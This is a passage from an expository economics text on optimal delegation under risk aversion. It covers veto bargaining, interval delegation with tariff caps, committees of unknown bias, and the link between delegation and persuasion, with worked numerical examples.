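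None of this depends on the principal being less risk-averse than the agent, since variance reduces both parties' payoffs by the same amount. A worst-case principal takes the worst case over states but an ordinary average over the lottery, so a coin toss can insure against an unfavourable state. This differs from having a very concave utility, which applies to every outcome, whether chance or the state produced it.

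The simpler random rule described earlier for b = ½, which imposes ¼ a third of the time, has an expected loss of at most 3/16, or about 0.19. But if the state is 1 and the draw imposes ¼, the principal loses 9/16, or about 0.56. With the fixed option ½, the principal never loses more than 0.25. As the principal's utility becomes more concave, the largest possible error increasingly determines the principal's choice, and the principal eventually prefers the fixed option.

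The protection also leaves the principal worse off on average if the principal's fears prove unfounded. With equally likely states and b = ½, the best random rule loses about 0.146 on average, compared with 0.083 from imposing ½. The random rule also has no advantage for a principal who is certain that the least favourable distribution is the true one. That distribution puts probability 0.18 on state 0 and 0.30 on state 1, and spreads the rest between 0 and ½. Under it, imposing 0.408 without asking the agent loses 0.166 on average, the same as the random rule. But if the state turns out to be 1, the fixed option loses 0.35, while the random rule still loses only 0.166 on average.

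## Bargaining under a veto: when caution favours more choice

A principal who controls the menu may still be unable to make the agent choose from it. A legislature that wants a large reform can write whatever bill it likes, but the president can veto it and leave the law as it is. In Kartik and colleagues' model of this kind of bargaining, a more risk-averse principal gives the agent more choice.

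The principal is a proposer and the agent is a vetoer. Options are numbers, the status quo is 0, and the proposer's favourite option is 1. The proposer's utility, u(a), is concave and does not depend on any state. The vetoer's favourite option, t, is private information, and the vetoer's loss from option a is (a − t)². The proposer offers a menu, and the vetoer picks from it or keeps the status quo. The vetoer therefore chooses the available option closest to t.

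In Hu and Lei's model, the state affected the principal's preferences but not the agent's. Here t affects the vetoer's preferences but not the proposer's, so it matters to the proposer only because it determines which offers the vetoer will accept. A proposer who knew t would offer 2t if t were below ½, because the vetoer would find 2t exactly as good as 0, and would offer 1 otherwise.

A proposer who does not know t has to weigh the size of the change against the risk of a veto. Options below 0 or above 1 never help the proposer. Option 1 always belongs on the menu, because any vetoer who picks it would otherwise have picked something the proposer likes less. Full discretion therefore means offering every option from 0 to 1.

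### One offer or the whole range

Suppose that t lies between 0 and 1 with density 2t, so that high values are more common than low ones and the chance that t is below x is x². The proposer is risk-neutral, with u = a. If she offers only option 1, vetoers with t above ½ accept it, and her expected payoff is 0.75. Under full discretion, every vetoer picks t, and her expected payoff is the average of t, about 0.667. She therefore makes the single offer.

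A proposer with u = 2a − a² is more risk-averse in the strict sense of Pratt's theorem, since 2a − a² is an increasing concave transformation of a between 0 and 1. The single offer still yields 0.75, because this utility is also 0 at the status quo and 1 at option 1. Full discretion now yields 2 · ⅔ − ½ = 0.833, so this proposer prefers it. Rewriting the utility as 1 − (1 − a)² shows why:

E[u] = 1 − (1 − E[a])² − Var(a).

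The single offer gives an average of 0.75 with a variance of 0.188, while full discretion gives a lower average of 0.667 but a much lower variance of 0.056.

This section compares two proposers who face the same vetoer. The proposer's utility is not a concave transformation of the vetoer's, since a vetoer with t = ½ is indifferent between 0 and 1 and the proposer is not. If every option on the menu is certain, the vetoer's attitude to risk makes no difference.

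### What a gap in the menu does

Suppose the proposer starts from full discretion and removes the options between 0.4 and 0.6. Vetoers with t between 0.4 and 0.5 then move down to 0.4, and those with t between 0.5 and 0.6 move up to 0.6. If all values of t in the gap are equally likely, outcomes become more dispersed but keep the same average (a mean-preserving spread), which hurts a risk-averse proposer but not a risk-neutral one. If the density falls across the gap, more vetoers move down than up, so the average outcome also falls and even a risk-neutral proposer loses.

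The proposer can produce any smaller menu by cutting gaps like this one. So if the density of t never rises between 0 and 1, full discretion is the best menu for every concave u.

If the density rises, a gap in the menu between 0.4 and 0.6 moves more vetoers up than down, so the proposer must weigh a higher average action against a wider spread. With density 2t, 11 per cent of vetoers move up to 0.6 and 9 per cent move down to 0.4. The gap raises a risk-neutral proposer's payoff by about 0.0007 and lowers the payoff of a risk-averse proposer with u = 2a − a² by the same amount.

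The general condition uses F(t), the probability that the vetoer's favourite option is at most t, its density f(t), and κ, the lowest value of −u″ between 0 and 1. Kartik and colleagues prove that full discretion is optimal if

κF(t) − u′(t)f(t)

never falls as t rises from 0 to 1. Differentiating and rearranging gives a condition that is easier to read:

f′(t)/f(t) ≤ −u″(t)/u′(t) + κ/u′(t).

The left side is the proportional rate at which the density rises. The first term on the right is the proposer's coefficient of absolute risk aversion, and the second is never negative. A density that never rises therefore always meets the condition. Any density that is positive throughout the range also meets it if the proposer is risk-averse enough.

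For example, the density ½ + t rises slowly enough that the risk-averse proposer with u = 2a − a² does better with full discretion, which gives an expected utility of 0.75, than with the single offer, which gives 0.625. The risk-neutral proposer would prefer the single offer, which also gives 0.625, because full discretion would give only 0.583.

With density 2t, the condition fails for t below a third, because near 0 the density rises steeply relative to its level. Vetoers with t between 0.1 and 0.2 are three times as common as those with t below 0.1. The proposer with u = 2a − a² therefore gains by dropping the lowest options. The best menu runs from ½ to 1 and gives an expected payoff of 0.839, slightly more than full discretion.

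The results also assume that t can be as low as 0, so almost any minimum offer risks a veto. If t were always at least 0.3, every vetoer would find 0.6 at least as good as the status quo, and even an extremely risk-averse proposer would have no reason to offer less.

### Why the risky project came out differently

In the example of the firm and the risky project, greater risk aversion led the principal to ban the project, because the project was a gamble and banning it left the firm with a sure 36. The proposer in the bargaining model dislikes dispersed outcomes just as much as that principal did, but here the middling options are certain, and removing them leaves the proposer with a gamble on whether the vetoer will accept something larger.

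The effect of caution on the menu therefore depends on what the agent will do without the excluded option. A more cautious principal has more reason to exclude an option if the agent would then fall back on something safe that the principal finds acceptable, and more reason to keep it if some agents would move to one extreme and some to the other. Dessein's comparison of vetoes with full discretion is similar, since the veto replaced the manager's predictable overspending with an uncertain amount.

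### A minimum offer

A menu that contains everything from some minimum c up to 1 falls between the single offer and full discretion. Kartik and colleagues prove that a menu of this form is optimal, even among menus with lotteries, if the density of t is log-concave and the proposer's utility is linear, quadratic or a weighted average of the two. A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, as it is for uniform, normal and exponential distributions.

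Raising the minimum slightly has two effects. Vetoers with t between c/2 and c, who choose the minimum, now accept a slightly higher option. Vetoers with t just above c/2 switch to the status quo. At the best minimum between 0 and 1, the gain and the loss balance:

2u′(c)[F(c) − F(c/2)] = f(c/2)[u(c) − u(0)].

Suppose the density is again 2t and the proposer's utility is γ(2a − a²) + (1 − γ)a. If γ is above a third, the best menu runs from (1 + γ)/(4γ) to 1. If γ is a third or less, the proposer offers only option 1, so a small amount of risk aversion doesn't change the offer. At γ = ½, the single offer and full discretion both give the proposer an expected utility of 0.75, while a menu from 0.75 to 1 gives 0.763.

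A range also does better for the proposer than a single compromise. In Steven Matthews's 1989 model, the vetoer can send a message before the proposer makes one offer. Vetoers with low t threaten a veto and receive a smaller offer, while the rest are offered option 1 and accept it. With u = 2a − a² and density 2t, the proposer would get the following payoffs.

| What the vetoer can choose besides the status quo | Chance of a veto | Proposer's payoff |
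|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 25% | 0.750 |
| Option 0.78, the best single offer | 15% | 0.807 |
| Option 0.73 or option 1, depending on the message | 13% | 0.822 |
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0% | 0.833 |
| Anything from ½ to 1 | 6% | 0.839 |

The vetoer also does at least as well with the range from ½ to 1 as with any of the first three arrangements, whatever t is. Kartik and colleagues prove that, under some regularity conditions, this holds more generally when a range is optimal. A proposer who lowers a single offer does worse with every vetoer who would have accepted the higher one. Lowering the minimum of a range doesn't change what vetoers choose if they already pick something above it, so a proposer offering a range is more willing to compromise.

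If moderate vetoers are rare, so that the density first falls and then rises, a risk-neutral proposer may do best to offer a range of low options and option 1, with nothing in between. Without the low options, too many reluctant vetoers would choose the status quo, but removing the options in between moves more vetoers up than down.

### More caution, closer alignment

Among menus that run from a minimum up to 1, a more risk-averse proposer never sets a higher minimum. The utilities u = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ become more risk-averse as n rises. With density 2t, the best minimum falls from 1 at n = 1 to 0.5 at n = 2, 0.30 at n = 3 and 0.22 at n = 4. The minimum approaches 0 but never reaches it, because hardly any vetoers have t close to 0.

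A proposer whose preferences are closer to the vetoer's gives less discretion, contrary to the ally principle. For u = 2a − a², the best minimum is 0 if all values of t are equally likely, 0.5 if the density is 2t, and 0.73 if it is 3t². When high values of t are more likely, a veto is less of a risk, so the proposer has less reason to compromise.

This result requires the ratio of the new density to the old one to rise throughout the range. Kartik and colleagues report that some weaker kinds of shift towards higher t can increase discretion. Raising the status quo towards 1 can also increase it, even though this brings the fallback closer to what the proposer wants.

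One application is a salesperson who earns more commission on better products and decides which ones to show a customer. If the commission becomes a more concave function of quality, the salesperson shows a larger set. Customers who care more about quality see a smaller set, because they are more likely to buy the best product when it is the only one on offer.

Another example is the doctrine of lesser-included offences in American criminal trials, which lets a jury convict a defendant of a less serious offence than the one charged, such as manslaughter instead of murder. In the model, the prosecutor wants the highest penalty and the jury wants one that fits the crime, so the doctrine works like full discretion for the jury. It hurts a risk-neutral prosecutor who would otherwise let the jury choose only between murder and acquittal. A sufficiently risk-averse prosecutor would have included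 the lesser charges anyway, to avoid an acquittal.

The model predicts that a legislature gives the executive more discretion when the two disagree more. Kartik and colleagues point to the funding of the Iraq war in 2007. Congress passed a bill with an April 2008 deadline for withdrawing American troops, and President George W. Bush vetoed it. The law that followed replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress, which gave the president more discretion. The example fits the model, but it is a single case, and legislatures also delegate to use the executive's expertise. Kartik and colleagues note that an empirical test would have to separate the two motives.

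### Adding a lottery to the menu

The proposer can sometimes gain by offering a lottery. In an appendix, Kartik and colleagues give an example with a risk-neutral proposer and a density that rises everywhere except in a short stretch around ½, such as 0.45 to 0.55, where it falls. Among menus without lotteries, the best contains only option 1. The proposer would like vetoers in the stretch around ½ to choose ½, because slightly more of them have t below ½ and would otherwise keep the status quo. But a sure ½ would attract everyone with t between ¼ and ¾, including many who would have accepted option 1.

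A lottery with the same average attracts fewer vetoers. Suppose it gives option 0.1 with probability 5/9 and option 1 with probability 4/9. Vetoers dislike the risk, so only those with t between 0.45 and 0.55 choose the lottery over both 0 and 1. The proposer, who cares only about the average, gains. As in the previous section, risk deters risk-averse agents from choosing an option the principal does not intend for them.

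A judicial nominee with a thin record resembles such a lottery. Kartik and colleagues give the example of John Roberts, who had been a judge for only two years when President George W. Bush nominated him to the Supreme Court in 2005. In 2020 Vice President Mike Pence called Roberts "a disappointment to conservatives". The appointment is for life, so the Senate cannot reverse its decision once the judge's views become clear.

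The model does not imply that presidents should generally prefer such nominees. The conditions for full discretion, and those for a range with a minimum, also ensure that no lottery can improve on the menu. The proof replaces each lottery with its average option, which a risk-averse proposer likes at least as much. The vetoer may then want to misreport t, so the proof adds a penalty for this to the proposer's objective, using κ to set its size. If the best menu is still optimal in this easier problem, the proposer cannot gain from lotteries.

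### Returning with a better offer

The proposer also has to commit to making no new offer after a veto. For example, when the density is 2t, the risk-neutral proposer offers only option 1. After a veto, the proposer would infer that t is below ½ and want to offer about 0.58. A vetoer with t = 0.55 would accept option 1 if it were the only chance of change, but would veto it if a second offer of 0.58 were likely to follow.

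Full discretion largely avoids this problem, because vetoers can get their favourite option immediately and have no reason to wait. For other menus, Ali, Kartik and Kleiner (2023), in *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, study what happens if the proposer cannot commit to future offers. When both sides are patient, the vetoer's private information can largely cancel the proposer's bargaining power in some equilibria. Under some conditions, there are also equilibria in which the proposer does as well as with commitment. Ali and colleagues attribute these equilibria to the vetoer having a favourite option, and so welcoming more change only up to a point.

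### A better way out for the agent

The vetoer's only alternative to the menu is the status quo. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* allows for a set of outside options, possibly including lotteries, and proves that better outside options, meaning ones at least as good for the agent in every state, enlarge the best delegation set. The result assumes that the principal wants an option higher than the agent's favourite by the same amount in every state, and that the density of the state is log-concave. It also assumes that the two parties' payoffs are equally curved, as with quadratic losses, so it does not depend on one being more risk-averse than the other. The best rule sets a minimum and lets the agent choose anything above it or take an outside option. As the outside options improve, the minimum falls or stays the same.

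In the risky project example, a better fallback for the agent had the opposite effect, because it made the agent bolder but did not let the agent avoid a ban. Here, the outside options let the agent avoid the principal's rule, so a tighter rule may lead the agent to use them.

The equipment manager, who wants to overspend by 25, illustrates this in reverse, with a ceiling of 75 instead of a minimum. Suppose the manager can reject the ceiling and appeal to the company's owner, who always grants a budget of exactly 155. The manager then appeals whenever demand justifies spending more than 90. These appeals raise head office's average loss from about 417 to about 737, more than the 625 it would lose by letting the manager spend freely.

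Head office should therefore raise the ceiling to 95, the lowest ceiling at which the manager never gains by appealing, and accept a loss of 490. If the owner would grant 175, the manager would not appeal even with a ceiling of 75, so head office could keep that ceiling. If the owner would grant 125, head office could do no better than let the manager spend freely.

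## Tariff caps and committees: how much more concave the principal's payoff is

The equipment manager's ceiling and the vetoer's range with a minimum are both examples of interval delegation. Amador and Bagwell (2011), in *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps*, give a general test for when an interval is the best delegation set. The test compares the curvature of the principal's payoff with that of the agent's, and this comparison matters most when the principal can attach a cost to some options.

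### An index of relative concavity

Options are numbers, and the state θ lies in an interval, with density f and cumulative probability F. The agent's payoff is

v = θa + b(a),

where b is strictly concave, so the agent wants a higher option in a higher state. The principal's payoff u(a, θ) is concave in a. The equipment manager fits this form with b(a) = 25a − a²/2, because v then differs from −½(a − θ − 25)² only by a term that no choice can change.

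The index of relative concavity, κ, is the lowest value of u″/b″ over all options and states, where primes denote derivatives with respect to a. Equivalently, κ is the largest multiple of the agent's payoff that one can subtract from the principal's and keep the result concave. If head office's payoff is −½(a − θ)², κ is 1.

Unlike Pratt's coefficient, κ depends on the scale of the utility function. Tripling u triples κ but doesn't change the principal's choices among lotteries over options. This doesn't affect the result of the basic test, because the test also includes the slope of u, which triples too.

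### When an interval is best

Write â(θ) for the agent's favourite option. Consider a ceiling without a floor, which binds in states above some θH. Three conditions together ensure that no other delegation set is better for the principal:

- κF(θ) − u′(â(θ), θ)f(θ) never falls as θ rises to θH;
- for every θ above θH, the average of u′ at the ceiling over all states from θ upwards is at most κ(θ − θH), and the two are equal at θH;
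- in the lowest state, the principal does not want a higher option than the agent does.

The first condition rules out gaps below the ceiling. As in the bargaining model, where the test has the same form, a gap makes the agent choose a lower action in some states and a higher one in others, and the added variability hurts the principal more when κ is high. If the agent wants too much, the gap reduces the harm he does in the lower of these states and increases it in the higher ones. A gap can therefore benefit the principal only if the higher states are much rarer or the bias is much smaller there.

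If the second condition holds, the ceiling is in the right place and the principal should not add an option above it. In state θ, a slightly higher ceiling would benefit the agent at the rate θ − θH. The condition requires the principal's average rate of benefit across states θ and above to be at most κ times the agent's rate. With the ceiling of 75, θH is 50. When demand justifies at least 80, it justifies 90 on average, so head office would benefit from a higher ceiling at the rate 90 − 75 = 15. The manager's rate at 80 is 80 − 50 = 30.

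Head office cannot act on its 15 because it cannot raise the ceiling only for those states. When demand justifies 80, the manager wants 105 and is indifferent between 75 and 135. To attract the manager only when demand is higher than that, head office would have to offer 135, which is too much for an average demand of 90. At θH itself, the two sides of the condition are equal because the ceiling must equal average demand over the states where it binds, and demand between 50 and 100 averages 75.

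The third condition is why there is no floor, since a manager who always wants too much doesn't need one. If the principal does want a floor, the second condition applies to it with the directions reversed.

For many common payoffs, including quadratic losses on both sides, Amador and Bagwell prove that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. These are payoffs of the form

u = A[b(a) + B(θ) + C(θ)a],

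where A is a positive number and B and C are any functions of the state. In this family κ is simply A.

### Putting a price on large requests

Now suppose the principal can require some wasteful effort for certain options. This is money burning again, and here both parties lose the same amount, t. Head office might, for example, demand a long report for any large budget. Writing the report takes the manager's time, and head office may share the loss because it has to pay a higher salary to keep a manager who expects to write such reports.

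Allowing money burning puts the two payoffs in common units, so the size of κ now matters. Amador and Bagwell show that an interval without money burning is still optimal if the three conditions hold with min(κ, 1) in place of κ. The conditions are therefore unchanged if the principal's payoff is at most as concave as the agent's, and stricter if it is more concave.

To see why, let the manager's loss be (a − θ − 25)² and head office's be A(a − θ)², so κ = A. Suppose head office keeps the free ceiling of 75 but also offers 78 to a manager who first does paperwork that adds 171 to each side's loss. When demand justifies 80, the larger budget reduces the manager's loss from 30² = 900 to 27² = 729, a saving of exactly 171, so the manager takes the offer only when demand justifies more than 80. In those states, head office's loss from wrong spending falls by 81A on average. Head office therefore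 gains from making the offer if 81A exceeds 171, which means A must be above about 2.1.

This argument holds for all the payoffs in the family above. Under the ordinary conditions, the principal's average gain from such an offer is at most A times the agent's gain, before paperwork, in the state where the agent is just indifferent to accepting. The paperwork must cost as much as the agent gains in that state, or the agent would also accept in lower states. So if A is at most 1, the principal's average gain never exceeds the cost of the paperwork.

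For the manager, the stricter second condition is θ − 50 ≥ A(θ − 50)/2, which holds when A is at most 2. The ceiling therefore remains optimal as long as head office's payoff is at most twice as concave as the manager's. This agrees with an earlier solution by Ambrus and Egorov for quadratic losses and equally likely states, which Amador and Bagwell recover as a special case. Their formulas give these results for the manager.

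| A | Spending without paperwork | Spending when demand justifies 100 | Head office's loss under the ceiling | Head office's loss under the best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 75 | 75 | 417 | 417 |
| 2 | up to 75 | 75 | 833 | 833 |
| 3 | up to 50 | 87.5 | 1,250 | 1,172 |
| 4 | up to 25 | 91.7 | 1,667 | 1,389 |

At A = 3, spending any sum a above 50 lowers each side's payoff by an extra (a − 50)². The manager loses some freedom at moderate levels of spending, since spending 60 required no paperwork under the ceiling and now does. But when demand is very high, the division gets more money than it did under the ceiling.

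A measures how much paperwork head office would accept to get spending right, not how averse it is to risk. A head office with A = 3 ranks every lottery over budgets exactly as one with A = 1 does, and the two differ only in how much paperwork they would accept. This is also why paperwork can help where randomising over budgets could not. With quadratic losses, a lottery's variance lowers head office's payoff by A times as much as it lowers the manager's, so raising A also increases head office's loss from using randomisation as a deterrent.

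### Tariff caps

Amador and Bagwell apply the test to trade agreements. Two governments negotiate before they know how hard the importing country's producers will press for protection. Later the importing government learns this and sets its tariff within the limits of the agreement. The importing government is the agent, and the principal is the two governments together, who want to maximize their joint welfare.

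The option a is the profit of domestic producers, which rises with the tariff. The state θ is the weight that the importing government puts on this profit, and b(a) is the sum of consumer surplus and tariff revenue. If g(a) is the exporting country's welfare, the payoffs are

v = θa + b(a), u = θa + b(a) + g(a).

A higher tariff lowers the price that exporters receive, so g falls as a rises. The importing government ignores this harm and sets its tariff too high in every state. The agreement therefore needs no minimum tariff.

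Here κ is the lowest value of 1 + g″/b″. Under common assumptions about supply and demand, g is convex, so κ is below 1. The two governments' joint payoff is then less concave than the importing government's own payoff, so greater risk aversion cannot be the reason for the cap, but the harm to exporters is sufficient to justify it.

A tariff cap without money burning is the best agreement if the density of θ never falls, κ is at least ½, and average pressure is high enough for the cap to leave the importing government some choice of tariff. This remains true if g is concave and κ exceeds 1. The stricter conditions are then easy to meet, because pressure from producers changes joint welfare by the same amount as the importing government's own welfare. In the manager example, by contrast, raising A also made demand more important to head office than to the manager.

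With linear supply and demand, κ is ⅔. In Amador and Bagwell's example, a tariff of about 0.167 per unit stops all trade. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 1.6.

| θ | Tariff without an agreement | Tariff that maximises joint welfare | Tariff under the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| 1.3 | 0.094 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| 1.6 | 0.141 | 0.129 | 0.094 |

The cap binds in half of all cases. The tariff is still higher than joint welfare justifies when pressure is low, and the cap keeps it lower than joint welfare justifies when pressure is highest. If the top of the range of θ rises towards 1.75, the cap rises towards the tariff that stops trade, and the agreement no longer restricts anyone. At 1.75, joint welfare is highest with no trade.

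Members of the World Trade Organization negotiate maximum tariffs, known as bound tariffs, instead of exact ones, and many apply tariffs below these maximums. Trade economists call the difference binding overhang. The model accounts for both facts, but it is not a test of whether private information about political pressure causes them.

### A committee of unknown bias

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner 2018) studies a principal who does not know how far the agent's aims differ from its own. A legislature asks an expert committee to draft a bill, a. The state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The legislature wants a = θ and the committee wants a = θ + k, where only the committee knows its bias k. Each side's loss is the distance between the bill and that side's favourite option, raised to a power ℓ of at least 1.

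The legislature can publish several delegation sets. The committee picks one before it learns the state θ, then chooses an option from that set after learning it. If the legislature knew the bias k, it would set a cap of 1 − k for any bias below ½, whatever the power ℓ, so its dislike of risk would not affect the cap.

Uncertainty about the bias changes this. Suppose that the legislature sets one cap, c, for everyone and that every possible bias is below c. A small increase in the cap neither helps nor harms the legislature when

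(1 − c)^ℓ = E[k^ℓ].

The shortfall in the highest state, 1 − c, is thus a certainty equivalent in the sense of the first section, because the legislature would find a sure bias of that size exactly as bad as the uncertain one. For biases of 0.2 and 0.4 with equal probability, the best single cap is 0.7 when ℓ is 1, 0.684 when ℓ is 2 and 0.659 when ℓ is 4, and it approaches 0.6 as ℓ grows. Raising ℓ applies an increasing concave transformation to the legislature's payoff, so by Pratt's definition the legislature becomes more risk-averse. The committee always picks the allowed option nearest its favourite, so its own value of ℓ does not affect the choice of the cap. In this case, greater risk aversion leads to a tighter cap, because a high cap exposes the legislature to the chance that the committee is the more biased kind.

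The legislature would prefer to give the more biased committee the lower cap, but it cannot do this with intervals alone. If one interval contains another, both committees take the larger one. If neither contains the other, the more biased committee is more attracted to the higher interval. Tanner proves that a single interval for all committees is at least as good as any choice among intervals.

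### What a gap does

The remaining tool is a gap in the set meant for the less biased committee. For example, the legislature could remove the options between 0.4 and 0.6 for a committee with k = 0.2. Without the gap, the committee overshoots the legislature's ideal by 0.2 whenever θ is between 0.2 and 0.4. With the gap, it chooses 0.4 when θ is between 0.2 and 0.3, so its overshoot falls from 0.2 to 0.1 as θ rises. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.4, it chooses 0.6, and its overshoot falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

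Over the whole stretch, the overshoot is now equally likely to be anything between 0.1 and 0.3. Its average is still 0.2, so the gap has produced a mean-preserving spread. A legislature whose loss is the distance is indifferent to the gap, because the overshoot stays positive and only its average matters. If the loss is the squared distance, the average loss over the stretch rises from 0.04 to about 0.0433. If a legislature with a strictly concave payoff offers everyone the same set, it always does better to fill in the gap.

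This argument gives a simple reason for interval delegation when the bias is known. As Tanner notes, Melumad and Shibano proved the result for quadratic losses in 1991, and the argument from spreads extends it to every strictly concave loss that is symmetric around the ideal. The argument requires equally likely states, because if the density varied across the gap, the average overshoot could change as well.

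### When a choice of sets helps

A gap may still be worth its cost if it stops the more biased committee from taking the set with the higher cap. Let the loss be the distance itself, so that ℓ is 1, and let the biases again be 0.2 and 0.4. The following sets come from one of Tanner's examples. (Tanner gives the smaller bias as 0.1, but the best single cap would then be 0.75, not the 0.7 in the example.)

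| Rule | Loss with the less biased committee | Loss with the more biased committee | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set for both, from 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.1650 | 0.2450 | 0.2050 |
| A choice between 0.2–0.4 with 0.6–0.7, and 0.4–0.69 | 0.1650 | 0.2441 | 0.2045 |
| The best cap for each, if the legislature knew the bias | 0.1600 | 0.2400 | 0.2000 |

The less biased committee takes the more extreme set, the one with the gap, because it values the low options between 0.2 and 0.4. The more biased committee never wants those options but often wants something between 0.4 and 0.6, so it takes the unbroken set and accepts the slightly lower cap.

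The gain is only about a tenth of what the legislature would gain from knowing the bias. A wider gap raises it to about a third if the less biased committee may choose anything from 0.2 to 0.4 or exactly 0.72, and the other set runs from 0.4 to 0.684.

Tanner proves that a choice of this kind is optimal when ℓ is below 2 and all biases are below ½. When ℓ is 2 or more, one cap for all committees is optimal, however many kinds of committee there are and however likely each is. The proof takes any set with gaps, fills them in, and then lowers the cap until the committee that chose the set is as well off as before. When ℓ is at least 2, filling in a gap helps the legislature at least as much as it helps the committee, and lowering the cap hurts the legislature less than it hurts the committee. More biased committees like the new set less than the old one, so the change gives them no reason to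 switch to it. This leaves a choice among intervals, and a single interval can serve the legislature at least as well.

Tanner concludes that a sufficiently risk-averse principal should offer everyone the same discretion, but the model does not quite isolate the principal's risk aversion, because ℓ is the same for both sides. A narrow gap of width 2δ causes the legislature a loss roughly proportional to δ³, since the committee was already overshooting and the gap only spreads the overshoot. The committee that the gap is meant to deter suffers a loss proportional to δ^(ℓ + 1), because without the gap it would have had exactly what it wanted. When ℓ is below 2 and δ is small, the second loss is much larger than the first, so the gap deters that committee at little loss to the legislature.

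That comparison depends on the committees' loss function ℓ. Suppose the legislature's loss is quadratic but the committees' loss is equal to the distance from their favourite option. The best single cap is then 0.684, but the legislature does slightly better by offering a choice between two sets, one made up of 0.2–0.4 and 0.56–0.684 and the other running from 0.4 to 0.676. So a risk-averse legislature may still want to offer a choice if the committees care enough about small departures from their favourite options.

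Regulators sometimes offer such choices. Tanner cites American telephone regulation, which let regional Bell companies choose among earnings-sharing plans and a price cap. The example shows that menus of rules are practical. It does not show that gaps separated the companies or that the regulators' attitude to risk explains the arrangement.

### Restricting options and restricting information

Few general results describe how discretion changes, and the best come from persuasion problems, where the agent may choose any option but does not know the state, and the principal decides how much to reveal. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2019), in *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, prove that each delegation problem in a broad class has an equivalent persuasion problem, and vice versa. In the persuasion problem, the principal groups neighbouring states and tells the agent which group contains the true state,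 or reveals some states exactly.

The equivalence swaps options and states, so the permitted options in the delegation problem become the boundaries between groups of states in the persuasion problem. The marginal payoff from option t in state s in one problem is the negative of the marginal payoff from option s in state t in the other. Every delegation set then gives the principal the same expected payoff as the corresponding division of the states, apart from a constant.

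A third problem shows why this works. Suppose a buyer with private tastes must decide whether to buy a product of unknown quality. The seller offers a menu of tests, each of which reveals only whether quality exceeds some cutoff. Choosing a cutoff from the menu is like choosing an option from a delegation set. The seller could publish the results of all the tests with the same effect, since the buyer would act only on the one that mattered. Publishing them divides the possible qualities into groups, as in persuasion.

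The two problems have different payoffs, and giving them the same payoffs generally leads to different outcomes. Suppose the state is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent wants to match it under a quadratic loss. If the principal reveals only whether the state is above ⅓, the agent chooses 1/6 when it is below ⅓ and ⅔ when it is above. If the principal instead lets an informed agent choose between 1/6 and ⅔, the agent chooses ⅔ only when the state is above 5/12, the midpoint between the two options.

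Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk use the equivalence to find the best way to regulate a monopolist who privately knows its costs. With linear demand and a single-peaked cost distribution, the regulator should set a price cap. The cap is higher if the monopolist can close down, much as the equipment manager's ceiling could rise if the manager could appeal.

### Which payoff has to become more convex

Curello and Sinander (2026), in *The comparative statics of persuasion*, ask which changes in payoffs lead the principal to reveal more, and then translate their answer into delegation. There, one rule gives more discretion than another if the agent's expected utility is at least as high in every state. The payoffs in their delegation model are

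v = θa − c(a), u = β(θ)a − c(a),

where c is strictly convex and β(θ) measures how much the principal values a higher option in state θ. The same function c appears in both payoffs, so the two parties are equally concave in a, and κ is 1.

In the equivalent persuasion problem, the principal's payoff from leaving the agent with an average belief x is

W(x) = ∫ (x − β(θ))f(θ) dθ, taken over all states θ up to x.

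Curello and Sinander compare the convexity of W, which depends on the conflict of interest and the distribution of states. This convexity does not measure how either party's payoff curves over options.

If we measure the equipment manager's spending from 25 upwards, the manager wants θ and head office wants θ − 25. The slope of W is then (x + 25)/100 between 0 and 100, so it rises from 0.25 to 1.25. Above 100 the slope is 1. W is therefore convex up to 100 and has a concave kink there. The last straight part of the graph, extended backwards, meets the curve at x = 50, the state above which the ceiling binds. With a bias of 10, the slope drops by only 0.1 at the kink, and the line meets the curve at 80. Head office then sets a ceiling of 90, and the manager is at least as well off in every state.

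The general result uses a loose notion of greater convexity. A function V is coarsely more convex than W if it meets two conditions between any two points where the graph of W never rises above its chord, the straight line joining the graph at those points. The graph of V must also never rise above its own chord, and it must lie strictly below that chord wherever the graph of W lies strictly below its chord. Adding a convex function to W, or applying an increasing convex transformation to W, produces a coarsely more convex function.

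Curello and Sinander prove that when W becomes coarsely more convex, the principal never responds by giving strictly less discretion, whatever c is, and that no other change in W guarantees this. But the principal may still choose a rule that gives the agent more in some states and less in others. To rule that out for every such change and every c, the old W must also have what they call the crater property. Roughly, any valley between two humps must be wide and shallow, with steep sides. Any smooth function that is first convex and then concave has this property.

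In delegation, W becomes coarsely more convex when a constant bias shrinks. It also does when the principal always wants less than the agent and high states become more likely, meaning that the ratio of the new density to the old one rises with the state, provided that β does too. If the principal always wants more than the agent, low states must become more likely instead. This fits the bargaining model, in which the proposer offered a wider range when vetoers usually wanted little change. For a constant bias that is not too large, W has the required shape if the density of states is log-concave and falls to zero at both ends. A uniform density does not fall to zero, but the manager example shows the same pattern.

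These results do not show whether a more risk-averse principal gives the agent less discretion. In persuasion, making the principal less risk-averse transforms W by an increasing convex function, so the theorem applies directly. In delegation, less risk aversion means transforming u, which is a different change. The model would then generally no longer apply, because u and v would no longer share the function c.

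Changing c for both parties together also has no predictable effect. In the equivalent persuasion problem, c determines the probability distribution over states. Curello and Sinander prove that no change in a smooth distribution of this kind leads the principal to reveal more for every possible W. This suggests that making both parties more cautious can widen the agent's discretion in some delegation problems and narrow it in others.

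## Fund managers: limits on holdings or changes to pay

The owner of the small firm could only ban the risky project or leave the choice to the manager. Suppose the owner can also tie the manager's reward to the firm's earnings, and the manager, still risk-neutral, cares only about this reward. A bonus equal to a tenth of the square root of earnings is 0.6 if the manager keeps the status quo, 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails. The manager then starts the project when p is above 0.6, which is almost exactly what the square-root owner wants. A cube-root bonus works the same way for the cube-root owner, who would otherwise ban the project.

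Changing the manager's pay can therefore work better than either a ban or discretion, because the manager still uses what they know to make the decision. But this requires that the owner can measure earnings and knows how the manager feels about risk, and that nothing else rewards the manager for taking risks. The last condition often fails in investment management.

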